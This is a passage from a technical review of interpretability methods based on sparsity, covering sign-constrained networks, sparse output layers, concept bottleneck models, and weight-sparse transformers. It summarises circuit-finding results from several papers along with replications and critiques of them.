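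"Exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, breaks this rule. It rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 0), then falls back to 0 at (1, 1). A non-negative network's output can't fall on the second step, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere. Such a network also can't predict a risk that is high when a blood result is either too low or too high. Wang and colleagues show that, with two inputs, it can't draw a boundary that slopes upwards or one that encloses a region.

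One negative weight in the output layer is enough for exclusive or:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Both hidden units are still sums, and only the output subtracts one from the other. Limiting the constraint to the first layer keeps each unit readable and lets the network represent far more functions. However, the units can cancel each other in later layers.

According to Ayinde and Zurada, Chorowski and Zurada showed that a non-negative network with suitable negative biases can sort any set of points into classes in any way. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but the two results are probably compatible because Chorowski and Zurada's network ends in a softmax, which compares scores. For example, let the score for "exactly one" be x₁ + x₂ and the score for "none or both" be 0.5 + 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (0, 0) the scores are 0 and 0.5, at (1, 0) they are 1 and 0.5, and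 at (1, 1) they are 2 and 2.5, so the correct class always has the higher score. All the weights are non-negative, but the answer depends on the difference between the scores, as in the example of the handwritten "2".

Optical networks are also restricted to non-negative weights, because there can't be a negative amount of light. *Artificial Neural Networks generated by Low Discrepancy Sequences* (2021) describes how such networks compensate by subtracting one weighted sum from another. This lets them represent the functions that the restriction rules out, but it also lets inputs cancel each other again, which makes the units harder to interpret.

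Another solution is to supply the opposite of an input as a separate input. Pinto and Paquette's features include both "repeated step" and "not repeated step", so a pattern can require that something did not happen. For the anion gap, one could supply minus chloride and minus bicarbonate. But if every input is available with both signs, non-negative weights can represent exactly what unrestricted weights can, so someone has to choose one sign for each connection for the constraint to have any effect.

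Fixing the signs of the weights can help a great deal when those signs are known. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) uses simulated circuits modelled on the retina, where biologists know which connections excite a neuron and which inhibit it. With every sign fixed in advance, training recovered the true circuits. Removing the sign constraints worsened recovery for both circuits tested, whereas removing the L1 penalty worsened it for only one. A clinician could likewise fix the signs of the weights for the anion gap from its formula, but for most pairs of gut microbes and metabolites, nobody yet knows the right sign.

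## Sparse output layers over features learned by a deep network

A person can interpret a unit with three inputs if the inputs are blood results or gut microbes, but not if they are pixels. In an image classifier, anything a person could name appears only after many layers have turned the pixels into a few thousand numbers, called *learned features*. Some of these respond to recognisable things, such as feathers or fences. A last dense layer then combines the learned features into one score for each class. If this layer is sparse instead, each score is an aggregate of only a few learned features, and the layers below can stay dense.

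### A path of penalties

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, freeze a trained network and refit only its last layer. They run the training examples through the network, record the features, and rescale each feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then fit a linear layer with the *elastic net*, a mixture of L1 and L2 penalties. For a single numerical output y and N examples with features xᵢ, it minimises

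(1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − β·xᵢ)² + λ[α‖β‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖β‖₂²].

For classification, the usual loss replaces the squared error. The L1 term sets some weights to exactly zero by soft thresholding. The L2 term makes strongly correlated features enter the model together, whereas L1 alone might pick one of them almost arbitrarily.

Freezing the network removes two difficulties of training sparse networks. The features have a fixed scale, so training cannot reduce the sparsity penalty by enlarging the features and shrinking their weights. The loss is also convex, so it has no poor local minima. Training can therefore start safely with no inputs, whereas Luo and Halabi's networks failed when they started that way.

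The path begins at the smallest λ that keeps every weight at zero:

λ_max = maxⱼ |Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ| / (Nα).

The first feature to enter is therefore the one most closely related to the output. Wong and colleagues lower λ in 100 steps of about 7% each, down to a thousandth of λ_max, and start each fit from the previous solution. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, computing the whole path takes about six hours on one graphics processor. The path is a series of layers with more and more connections, and a user can choose among them by comparing accuracy and sparsity. Wong and colleagues take the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data is within 5% of the best.

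With a sparse output layer, an ImageNet class needs only 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features, and a classifier of toxic comments needs fewer than ten. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, first with all of a layer's weights and then with only the largest weights for each class (ten for images, five for text).

| Task | Dense, all weights | Dense, largest only | Sparse, all weights | Sparse, largest only |
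|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Ten kinds of places | 83.3 | 83.6 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.5 | 53.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Insults | 72.7 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 75.8 |

Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on the text tasks. The dense sentiment classifier barely beats that when it keeps only its five largest weights, so those weights are a poor explanation of the full model. The sparse layer's five largest weights account for all of its accuracy on sentiment, but for comments labelled "severe toxic", the sparse layer also falls to 50% when it keeps only five weights.

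### Experiments with people

Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict what the network would do. They made ten tasks for each of 100 ImageNet classes and each kind of layer, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to complete them. Each task showed five features that the layer used for a class, without naming the class. Each feature appeared as a synthetic picture that strongly activates it, with its weight below. The workers then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the network gave the highest probability for that class.

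The workers were right in 63.0% of the tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one. Guessing would give 33.3%. When the correct photograph didn't belong to the class, the figures were 57.3% and 30.6%, so the workers were predicting the network's output and not just recognising an object.

Both layers use the same features of the same network, so the sparse layer's features were individually no clearer, but the five shown accounted for more of the class's score. The test was also fairly easy, because the correct photograph came from the top 0.01% of test images for the class and the other two came from much lower in the ranking. Each answer was a majority vote among up to five workers, and the vote was still wrong in 37% of the tasks. The network had been specially trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its images, because the synthetic pictures for ordinary networks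 are often hard to make out. Its sparse layer used 39 features per class and had an accuracy of 57.7%.

A test on toxic comments gives stronger evidence that a sparse layer can reveal something true about the original network. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to a language model that other researchers had retrained to stop treating mentions of religions or nationalities as signs of toxicity. They then listed the words that most activated each feature. Among the features that counted against toxicity, 43% of the words referred to identity groups, which suggested that mentioning such a group would make an abusive comment look harmless. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments flipped the sparse model's prediction in 74.4% of cases and the original dense model's prediction in 62.2%, although the dense layer's weights gave little sign of the problem.

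Sparse layers also make some errors easy to trace. On ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrects over 30% of the sparse layer's mistakes. When workers saw one of these misclassified photographs, they judged the responsible feature to be present 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature.

### Giving the features names

In all these experiments, someone had to work out what each feature meant from pictures or word lists. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the features have names from the start. The second-to-last layer has one unit for each concept, such as "red wings", and the last layer computes the class scores from these units. In the original version, people had to label the training images for every concept.

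Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace the human labels with the output of two other AI models. They prompt the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They delete names longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, and names too similar to a class, since the concept "lemon" would not usefully explain a prediction of "lemon". CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, then scores every training image for every remaining concept.

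Each concept unit is a weighted sum of the frozen network's features, with weights trained so that the unit is active on the images that CLIP scores highly for that concept. Oikarinen and colleagues standardise the unit's activations and the CLIP scores, cube every value and compute the cosine similarity between the two lists. Cubing gives the images with the strongest responses most of the influence, because a value of 3 becomes 27 while a value of 1 stays at 1. They discard any concept whose similarity is below 0.45 on held-out images. They then fit the last layer with Wong and colleagues' solver and choose λ so that each class keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights.

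| Images | Concepts | Dense layer | Sparse layer on unnamed features | Sparse layer on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 128 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 824 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 211 | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (365 scenes) | 2,202 | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4,505 | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

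On three of the five data sets, a sparse layer on named concepts is more accurate than an equally sparse layer on unnamed features. One likely reason is that each concept can use all the network's features, so 30 concepts can carry more information than 30 raw features. But this also makes the layer that computes the concepts dense and unreadable, like the network before it.

The names are therefore only as good as the match with CLIP. A perfect match would score 1, and a unit with a score of 0.45 can respond to much besides its concept. On ImageNet, the 4,505 concepts all come from 2,048 features, so one could write any class score as infinitely many sums of concepts with identical predictions for every image, just as one can mix the two linear units of the blood network. The elastic net selects one of these sums, but we can't tell from the predictions whether it is the right one.

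Information can also leak through a concept unit. *Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) cites two studies suggesting that concept units also encode other information when the concepts and classes are learned together. A unit for "red wings" might output 0.8 for one red-winged species and 0.9 for another, and the last layer could then tell the species apart by a difference unrelated to red wings. Oikarinen and colleagues train the concept units without the class labels, so training does not reward leakage. The last layer can still use other information in a unit that only loosely matches its concept, so a large weight on "red wings" shows that the unit matters for the class, but not that red wings do.

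### Relying on a single concept

Even when each class has only about 30 weights, explaining a single image can involve thousands of concepts. The label-free model for ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 30 concepts each, which gives some 30,000 connections, or about seven per concept. Nearly every concept therefore affects at least one class, and hardly any concept has a value of exactly zero on a given image. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) counted 4,238 of 4,521 concepts in use for the average image.

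Their own model breaks the network's activations down into recurring patterns and treats each pattern as a concept, without using a list of names. For each image, a gate subtracts a learned threshold from each concept's value and sets negative results to zero, which removes weak concepts. The model uses an average of only 21 of 3,000 concepts per ImageNet photograph. Its accuracy is 79.0%, compared with 78.1% for the label-free model and 80.9% for the original network.

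Schrodi and colleagues noticed that sparse weights made the classifier rely too much on a single concept, though they don't report how often. To counter this, they use *concept dropout*, which sets each concept to zero with a probability of 20% during training. A class that depends on one concept then loses all its evidence a fifth of the time.

Dropout spreads weight across concepts because this reduces the variance that dropout adds to a class's total. Suppose a class needs a total contribution of 1, and two concepts are equally good at providing it. The L1 penalty is the same whether one concept contributes 1 or each contributes 0.5. With 20% dropout and the usual rescaling that keeps the average unchanged, the variance of the total is 0.25 times the sum of the squared contributions, which is 0.25 for the single concept and 0.125 for the pair. Training therefore tends to spread the weight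 over both concepts, so dropout acts much like an L2 penalty and works against sparsity. Schrodi and colleagues found that more dropout generally led to more concepts per image, while a moderate amount could improve accuracy.

Someone still has to name the concepts by looking at images, and the names can be rough. In one example, the model mistook an electric ray for a stingray, scoring "electric ray" at 1.65 and "stingray" at 1.97. The largest contribution to the "stingray" score, 1.77, came from a concept labelled "blue/green dots". Two other concepts were labelled "blue dotted ray skin" and "dotted ray skin", which overlap with the first label and almost name the class. Another was labelled only with a question mark.

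### Five features per class

Even 25 weights are far more than the eight that laypeople struggled with in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn aim for an average of five weights, based on an old psychological finding that people can handle about seven things at once. They also limit the whole network to 50 features, so that a person could study them all. They call the result an *SLDD-Model*, for "sparse low-dimensional decision".

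Limiting the model to 50 features in total matters as much as limiting each class to five. Sparse models with all 2,048 features available still used 719 of them, many for a single class. A feature that simply detects cardinals does not explain why a bird is a cardinal. If 200 species share 50 features and each species uses five, each feature is used for 20 species on average.

Norrenbrock and colleagues first train a dense network with an extra loss term that encourages features to respond to different parts of the image. They select 50 features one at a time and fit the last layer along an elastic net path. Unlike Wong and colleagues, they then retrain the lower layers while keeping the sparse layer fixed. On ImageNet, the dense network's accuracy is 76.1%. Accuracy falls to 44.8% when each class uses five of the 50 features, and retraining raises it to 72.8%. So the dense network doesn't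 already contain 50 features that are enough for 1,000 classes. Retraining changes the features to fit the sparse layer, so they have to be named afterwards.

The bird images come with human labels for 312 attributes, which help in naming the features. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how much each feature's value rises when an attribute is present. Some features correspond to colours, others correspond to shapes such as a needle-like bill, and some don't match any attribute.

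Later versions simplify the weights. In an SLDD-Model they can be any number, positive or negative, whereas *Q-SENN* (2023) allows only one size of weight, with either sign. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, allow only 0 and 1 and give every class exactly five features. They choose the features and assign them to classes by solving one large optimisation problem. It rewards features that correlate with their classes, penalises similar features, and forbids two classes from having the same five. The lower layers then adapt to this assignment. Accuracy is close to that of the dense network:

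| Last layer | Features in total (birds) | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Elastic net, network frozen | 809 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 50 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |

All the sparse layers in the table have about five features per class. The frozen network does much worse with this few than with the 20 to 30 that Wong and colleagues used.

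Weights of 0 and 1 make two classes easy to compare, because the classifier chooses between them by the difference in their scores, and features they share cancel out. In one QPM, the Rottweiler and Doberman classes differ only in a feature that responds to the head. When a photograph of a Doberman doesn't show the head, the model classifies it as a Rottweiler, an error that a reader could have predicted from the weights.

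Pairs of classes that differ in only one feature are rare in QPM. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) therefore require many similar classes to share all but one of their features, and report 99% of the dense network's accuracy. If the distinguishing feature isn't visible, CHiQPM can return a set of classes that share the features it did find, such as several species of black bird.

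High accuracy doesn't show that the features are concepts, because a network could give each class an arbitrary set of five features out of 50, and there are 2.1 million such sets. The bird attributes provide a check, because species that look alike to people should share features. For the 25 most similar pairs of species, the similarity between their QPM weights is 47.9% of the similarity between their human labels. With five features per species, they therefore share at most 2.4 on average, whereas random sets of five would share 0.5. The SLDD-Model reaches only 29.2%, less than the dense layer's 34.0%. QPM's assignment is not arbitrary, but two species can share the right number of features even if each feature is a mixture of unrelated things.

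### Features with several meanings

Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) found in *MonoQPM* that many features are such mixtures. They trained QPMs on a combined set of 200 bird species and 196 car models. Birds and cars share few traits besides colour, which is little help in identifying a car model because one model comes in many colours. Yet the network assigned many of the 50 features to both birds and cars. Any name given to such a feature will be wrong for some of its classes.

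To separate a feature's meanings, the method records which units in the earlier layers are active when the feature responds. It reduces these patterns to a single number per image, chosen to keep the feature's classes apart, and then looks for clusters in these numbers. In the combined bird and car data, every cluster contained only birds or only cars, although the method had no information about which was which. The average feature had between 2.4 and 2.6 clusters on the birds, the cars and the combined set, and 4.9 on ImageNet, where a feature is used for 100 classes.

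These counts are less certain than the mixing of birds and cars. When Norrenbrock and colleagues clustered other descriptions of the same car images, the average count ranged from 1.4 to 8.1. They also show that splitting the features gives unlikely classes less false support. To include the correct ImageNet class 88% of the time, the split model needs a list of candidates only 66% as long as the original model's. But dividing each feature's classes into two groups of similar classes achieves most of the improvement on a closely related measure. The gain therefore shows that the features mix several things, but it gives little reason to trust any particular list of meanings.

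A class that uses only five features has a short formula, but those features can be hard to name. In QPM, a feature assigned to a gull class has a weight of 1 whether it responds to part of the gull or to something on a car.

### Two features for a galaxy

Wu (2025), in *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, makes the activations sparse instead of the weights. His network has 512 features before the last layer, keeps the four strongest for each image and sets the others to zero. The last layer is an ordinary linear one, so each galaxy's prediction is a weighted sum of four features, though different galaxies can use different features.

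One version predicts a galaxy's *metallicity*, the amount of oxygen relative to hydrogen in its gas, from a colour image. It relies almost entirely on two features. The first is active in 99.6% of galaxies, most strongly in red ones with a bright core, and raises the prediction. The second is active in 87.9%, most strongly in blue discs seen from the side, and lowers it. With only these two features, the model's typical error is 0.087 on a logarithmic scale, or about 22%, compared with 0.085 for an ordinary network. Metallicity varies by 0.207 among galaxies on the same scale.

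Wu contrasts this with an ordinary network whose 512 features he reduced to the two combinations that vary most between galaxies. Predictions from these two combinations had an error of 0.175, and he concludes that ordinary features are too entangled to combine simply. The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because an ordinary network with one output also ends in a weighted sum of its features, and this single combination predicts metallicity with the network's full accuracy. That sum may not be among the combinations that vary most. Predicting one quantity from two numbers is therefore unremarkable, and the value of Wu's features depends on whether each has a recognisable meaning.

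Wu described each feature by looking at the galaxies that activate it most, and his descriptions fit what astronomers already knew. Redder, more massive galaxies tend to contain more heavy elements. Wu uses earlier research to explain the link between edge-on discs and low metallicity. The telescope measured each galaxy's chemistry through a fibre that covers only part of the image. In an edge-on disc, the fibre also collects light from the metal-poor outskirts, which it would miss if the same galaxy faced the Earth. The negative weight on the "blue, edge-on disc" feature therefore partly reflects the viewing angle, even though the name may describe the feature well.

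## Language models trained with mostly zero weights

A sparse output layer makes only the last step of a network readable, because its inputs still come from millions of dense weights. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described small language models in which every layer is sparse and as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words, symbols or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The models in this section are transformers, like most current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token. The entries in this list are called *residual channels*, and most of the experiments use 2,048 of them. Each layer reads from the channels and adds the result of its computation back to them. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP layers process one token at a time and consist of ordinary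 units, called *neurons*.

Residual channels have no names, so a neuron with nonzero weights on three of them can't be interpreted until those channels are named. The names have to come from the tokens, whose learned embeddings are also sparse. A channel may therefore start out nonzero for only a few tokens, such as those with a double quotation mark. A person can name that channel, then a neuron that takes input from it, then the channel that neuron writes to, and so on through the layers.

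### Keeping the largest weights

Gao and colleagues use an L0 constraint, which limits the number of nonzero weights in each matrix. After every optimiser step, they keep a fixed number of the weights with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero. With a limit of two, a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 would become 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0.

A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still computes a gradient for every weight. But it starts from zero each time, so it stays nonzero only if a single step moves it past the smallest weight that the matrix keeps. This probably helps explain why the limit on nonzero weights has to tighten slowly. Training starts with dense matrices and reaches the final limit halfway through, or later for the largest and sparsest models. The learning rate also rises as the limit tightens, and without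 that rise, tightening the limit gradually did not help. On a small test problem, the random gates of Louizos and colleagues gave slightly worse predictions than this method at every level of sparsity.

The limit on nonzero weights applies to a whole matrix, so some neurons can keep many more connections than others. The only rule for single neurons is that each keeps at least four nonzero weights, which reduces the number of neurons that never activate. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron has at most a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary model.

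The results below come from models that combine sparse weights with sparse activations and one dense component. At most points inside the layers, the models keep only the strongest quarter of the activations. Gao and colleagues found that limiting activations mildly helps, but limiting them severely does harm. The two kinds of sparsity are hard to separate, since activations in the residual channels become sparser on their own as the weights do. The dense component is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, about 4.2 million in all, which supplies simple statistics on which token tends to follow which.

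### Smaller circuits for simple tasks

A *circuit* is the part of a network that carries out one task. Its nodes are neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. Its edges are the active connections between them.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model chooses a single or double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it chooses one or two closing brackets for a list. In a third, the correct continuation depends on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

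To find the circuit for a task, they attach an on-off switch to every node and train the switches while keeping the weights fixed. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data (*mean ablation*). They look for the fewest nodes that keep the loss on the task at 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer). They tune the search separately for each model and task, over 256 trial runs.

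The circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. This held at every level of task performance tested. Removing a circuit's nodes while leaving everything else in place made the model do very badly on the task.

Counting edges somewhat favours sparse models, because each node in a dense model can add hundreds of edges to the circuit, while a node in a sparse model adds a handful. The factor of 16 is a fair measure of how many weights a person has to look at, but it doesn't measure how many separate steps the calculation has.

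At a fixed width, allowing fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives smaller circuits and better predictions. If the number of neurons doubles, each has half as many connections on average, and there are more ways to arrange those connections. Longer training also improved predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger.

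Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and irregularly scattered zeros break up those blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise.

### Two neurons for a quotation mark

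The simplest circuit closes a string that began with a bracket and a quotation mark. Python requires the closing quotation mark to match the opening one. The tokenizer treats each bracket-and-quote pair as one token, so the model receives one of two opening tokens.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine the channels for these tokens. Neuron 985 is roughly the sum of the two token features. It is positive for both, so it detects either kind of quotation mark. Neuron 460 is roughly the difference between the features. It is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one, so it classifies the mark as double or single.

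Here a reader wants the sum and difference because the model uses them for different purposes, whereas replacing two formulas with their sum and difference made the blood results unreadable. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to determine which token to attend to and the second to determine what to copy. If the quotation mark gets an attention score of 5 and 19 other tokens get 0, a softmax puts 89% of the attention on the quotation mark, since e⁵ is about 148 and 148/(148 + 19) is about 0.89. The layer then copies 89% of the classifier's value to the last token. The model predicts a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

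The full circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so a person who read only their weights, without knowing the task, would have 32 more edges to explain. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that explaining them all is possible for this circuit. They also checked what the nodes respond to in ordinary code and found that some, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning.

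Brackets are harder for the model to track. One attention channel is active on every opening bracket, and the model averages it over all the tokens so far. If the channel is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, then after ten tokens a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 tells them apart. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one.

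The complete model makes this mistake on long lists, and so do dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment above a flat list also causes the sparse model to close two brackets. This is better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the interpretation of the circuit predicted errors in the unpruned model. However, the six channels in this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and minor parts that the description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task. They chose three circuits that looked simple and worked through them by hand, which took about a day each.

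### What the search for a circuit can invent

The search accepts any set of nodes that gives the right answers when the other nodes are turned off, but the full model may reach its answers differently.

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work with models trained on short, simple stories. The main result largely held. On two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Circuit size was measured in nodes, so the sparse models' advantage isn't limited to edge counts.

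The researcher then checked the circuits against the complete models. In one task, the model reads the start of a sentence about Leo or Rita and should continue with "he" or "she". About ten nodes are enough for this task. The researcher then changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, a nonsensical rule in English. The search still found about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. There is no reason for a model trained on stories to contain such a rule, so the search presumably assembled it from parts that normally do something else.

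Circuits for sensible tasks had similar problems. In the complete model, an attention head attended from the last token to the name. In the pruned model, it attended equally to every token, which still worked because the remaining channels were almost inactive except on names. Some nodes also changed their meaning: one was positive for male names in the complete model but negative for female names after pruning, and another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

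The clearest failure involved sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. The search used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. These two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. The researcher ran the search 100 times on this model and kept the 77 runs that did well on the original sentences. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both names had the same gender.

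One cause is *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales a token's list of numbers to a standard size. If the complete model contributes 10 units towards the right answer and 100 in unrelated directions, the right answer gets about 0.10 after rescaling to length 1. If pruning leaves 1 unit towards the right answer and 2 elsewhere, it gets 0.45, so a tenth of the evidence has more than four times the effect. When the researcher fixed the rescaling at the complete model's values, the circuits became much larger. They handled the same-gender sentences better in a wider model but worse in a narrower one, so the change didn't reliably make them more faithful.

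These criticisms apply to the pruning, not to the sparse training itself. A sparse model may well handle pronouns in a simple way that the search missed. The replication also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, a method called mean ablation. Mean ablation gave circuits of about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task, and those may be more faithful. Gao and colleagues had written that mean ablation is a weak test and that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one, in which the irrelevant nodes take values from other, randomly chosen text.

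The factor of 16 is harder to defend. Dense and sparse models go through the same search, but it may exaggerate the results more for one than for the other.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, shows that this can decide the result. He or she, working with image classifiers, removed 70% or 90% of the weights of a trained transformer, let it recover with further training, and looked for the nodes behind each class. Three safeguards made the comparison fairer:

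- The circuit has to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes.
- Normalisation can't amplify the remaining nodes beyond what happens in the complete model.
- Circuits from different models count as comparable only at sizes where they match their own models equally well.

With these safeguards in place, a dense model's circuit had 15.0% of the nodes on average, and the four models pruned by the main method had circuits that were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. The pruned models' circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. Without the second safeguard, their circuits looked smaller than the dense model's.

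Zhang also found evidence that carefully extracted circuits are real. When pruning had damaged a class, restoring the missing weights inside that class's original circuit undid most of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid far less.

These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues. Gao's models become sparse during training, and the sparsest keep one weight in 1,000, compared with one in ten in Zhang's sparsest. But the figure of 16 comes from a search without Zhang's safeguards. Deleting weights from a trained network is also evidently not enough to simplify what it does.

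*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides another independent test, on a larger model with much weaker sparsity. The model was the size of GPT-2 Small and was trained with 26.77 million nonzero weights, about a third of the usual number, and no limit on activations. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit hurt performance as it should. On the other two, removing it made almost no difference or helped, so those circuits weren't necessary for the model's answers. Since the model was only 68% sparse, these results provide little evidence about the models in which one in 1,000 weights is nonzero.

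### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights instead of circuits. They remove a single weight, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and test whether a short rule can describe when that weight matters. A search that can change only one weight has little room to create a new mechanism.

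The procedure is automatic:

1. Run the model on a body of text with and without the weight, and record how much the prediction changes at each token.
2. Collect the places that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side.
3. Show them to another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which proposes up to 100 rules. Each rule is a short program that looks at the tokens and answers yes or no.
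4. Score the rules and keep the best.

The score has two parts. *Recovery* measures how much of the damage disappears if the weight is present only where the rule says yes:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀)/(L_removed − L₀).

Here L₀ is the loss of the original model, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. The *inverse* is the recovery when the weight is restored only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse, and its score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

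Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3402, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3409, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.8, above the required 0.75. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all tokens, because a rule that always applied would achieve full recovery without explaining anything. In a real example from Gao and colleagues' model, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from", and it had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

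The best of 100 rules may score well by luck, so the final test uses ten new pieces of text. A weight counts as robustly interpretable if its average score on these texts is high enough and clearly above what noise would produce. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that pass. The second and third models come from the replication on simple stories, and Pythia-70m is an ordinary small language model.

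| Model | Same text that produced the rule | One new text | Ten new texts (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, varied text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and data. Sparse training raised the rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. The Python model's higher rate may be partly because code contains many fixed keywords that a simple rule can match.

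The strict test makes a large difference. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the check on a single new text. Much of the apparent success in dense models was luck. In Pythia, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights reflects the weights themselves, and the rest depends on the choice of text. In the sparse models, about 85–90% of the variation reflects the weights.

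Another part of the difference is how much each weight matters. A sparse model does all its computation with a few weights, so removing one has an effect large enough to describe. About a quarter of the sparse models' high-impact weights passed the robust test, while the dense models had hardly any weights with an effect that large. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models also do better among weights of similar impact, so impact explains only part of the difference.

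Even so, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no robust description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also count the zeros, which need no explanation, and conclude that the great majority of the parameters are interpretable. This count is generous, because a person trying to read a neuron cares about the nonzero weights, and at a rate of 15% only one or two out of nine would have a robust description.

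The rates are a lower bound, however. The rules look at nearby tokens and can't easily express that a word refers to a person, or that the text is inside an open string, so a weight with a clear role of that kind would fail the test. The rates also vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules. Stronger rule-writing models produce higher rates, although the order of the four models stays the same. Even when a weight passes, the rule describes only when the weight matters, not what it does there.

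One neuron in the Python model shows what a complete interpretation might look like. It responds to numbers and has nine active inputs. The procedure found a rule for each input. Some inputs matter for one-digit numbers, and others for two- or three-digit numbers. "Detects numbers" is therefore a fair name for the neuron, and a person can see which pieces it is made of. But this neuron was picked as a case study, and most weights in the model don't have such rules.

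### Few active neurons, dense weights

The model in *Sparse Transformer*, published in October 2026, limits activations but not weights. It has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight strongest stay active for any token. Using the labels for its neurons to sort new examples gave the correct result 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicts text equally well.

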